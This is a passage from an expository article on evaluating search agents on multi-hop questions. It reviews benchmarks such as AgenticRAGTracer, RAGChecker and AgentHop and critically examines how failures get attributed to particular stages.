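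The paper also used its diagnosis to design EvidenceLoop, a system that stores every piece of evidence with an identifier and checks each claim in a proposed answer against its source. With DeepSeek-R1 as the base model, sufficient knowledge stayed at 61.5% and the use of evidence rose from 15.6 to 23.8, as one would expect if the diagnosis was right. Correct answers rose only from 20% to 25%, which could be due to chance. In two comparisons with other base models, correct answers rose by 8 and 4.5 points, but sufficient knowledge rose too, so those gains can't all come from better use of the evidence.

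### AgenticRAGTracer: the same question at every length

Another way to locate a failure is to ask versions of the failed question with fewer hops. *AgenticRAGTracer* (You, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,305 Wikipedia questions in series that add one hop at a time. The first question in one series asks for the type of church in Amherst, Victoria, in 1857 (Wesleyan Methodist). The second asks which theological perspective is associated with that type of church (Arminianism), the third asks for the theologian behind it (Jacobus Arminius), and the last asks where he taught his sermons on the Epistle to the Romans (Amsterdam). If an agent answers the third question but fails the last, it can probably reach Arminius and is failing on the final hop.

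GPT-4o-mini wrote the questions. The builders discarded any that it could answer from memory or with one of the supporting documents missing. They also ran Wikidata-style queries to filter out names shared by several entities, which makes the benchmark cleaner but removes much of the difficulty of questions like the one about *Green*. Three people then reviewed every question.

You and colleagues tested 13 models as search agents. On questions that form a chain, GPT-5's exact-match score was 48.4% with two hops, 33.3% with three and 22.6% with four. These scores fit the multiplication rule well. If both hops of a two-hop question are equally hard and independent, 48.4% implies a success rate of 69.6% per hop, which predicts 33.7% for three hops and 23.4% for four.

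The LLM judge's grades for the same answers do not fit the rule. GPT-5 scored 70.0% on two-hop questions, 42.3% on three-hop and 39.3% on four-hop, while the rule predicts 58.6% for three-hop and 49.0% for four-hop. The close fit under exact match may therefore be a coincidence. Some of the variation is surely noise, since there were only 111 three-hop and 84 four-hop chain questions.

#### Depth and number of steps

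The paper reports each model's reasoning depth, which is the length of the longest version of each question it answered correctly, averaged over all questions. On four-hop chains, GPT-5 averaged 2.40 and GPT-4o averaged 1.02. The average seems to include questions the model answered in full, because some models average more than two on three-hop comparisons. GPT-5's 2.40 therefore combines complete successes with early failures, and does not show that GPT-5 typically fails between the second and third hops.

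Failed runs follow two patterns, which differ in the number of steps. On four-hop chains, correct runs took about four to five steps for every model. In incorrect runs, GPT-5 kept searching and averaged 8.25 steps, while DeepSeek-R1 gave up or answered early and averaged 2.76. You et al. attribute most failures to a bad initial plan. In their worked example, the agent invents a step about the first professional team that a kicker faced, which isn't in the question. But a long run may also be a result of failure, since an agent that can't find a passage may keep looking.

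You and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's poor results to retrieving too little information, an explanation open to a similar objection. On four-hop chains, GPT-4o requested an average of 1.8 documents per search, while GPT-5 requested 3.1 and Grok-4 requested 4.0. But Grok-3 requested 4.9 and had the same exact match as GPT-4o on those questions, 4.8%. Fetching more text evidently wasn't enough for Grok-3, so it might not have been enough for GPT-4o. Running GPT-4o again with more documents per search would test their explanation.

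### When an agent has no fixed stages

All these methods need some idea of what the stages were, but an agent may not follow the stages the benchmark expects. In one run that You and colleagues report, the question asks for a White House chief of staff, born in 1950, who took the job when Elaine Duke became Secretary of Homeland Security. The agent planned three searches, but the first returned an article on Duke that names John F. Kelly, and the agent answered correctly without the other two. A program that expected three hops would record two missing stages in this successful run.

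People also disagree about which stage is responsible for a failure. The same paper uses the Green question as an example of a flaw in MuSiQue. You et al. argue that a search tool can't find the passage about Miquette Giraudy because the passage never mentions the album. But a second search, for Hillage's name, can find it. One labeller would therefore attribute a failure on this question to retrieval or the benchmark, while another would blame the agent for not splitting the question.

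Coarser categories avoid some of these disputes. *RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) measures the retrieval and generation modules separately in eight systems. Its scores agreed with human judgements significantly better than earlier automatic scores did. But dividing a system into two modules doesn't locate the faulty hop. If a system searches for R.E.M.'s album instead of Hillage's, the retriever may return the right pages for that query, and the error will still look like poor retrieval.

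*AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) uses four categories designed for agents: retrieval, synthesis, tool calls and the management of a limited budget. Its 1,011 multiple-choice questions are about networks of scientific citations, not Wikipedia. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were within a point of each other in overall accuracy, but Opus retrieved more and Sonnet was better at combining what it had.

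According to the survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (November 2026), researchers still judge search agents mainly by their final answers, and step-by-step evaluations such as AgenticRAGTracer appear mostly in papers about evaluation.
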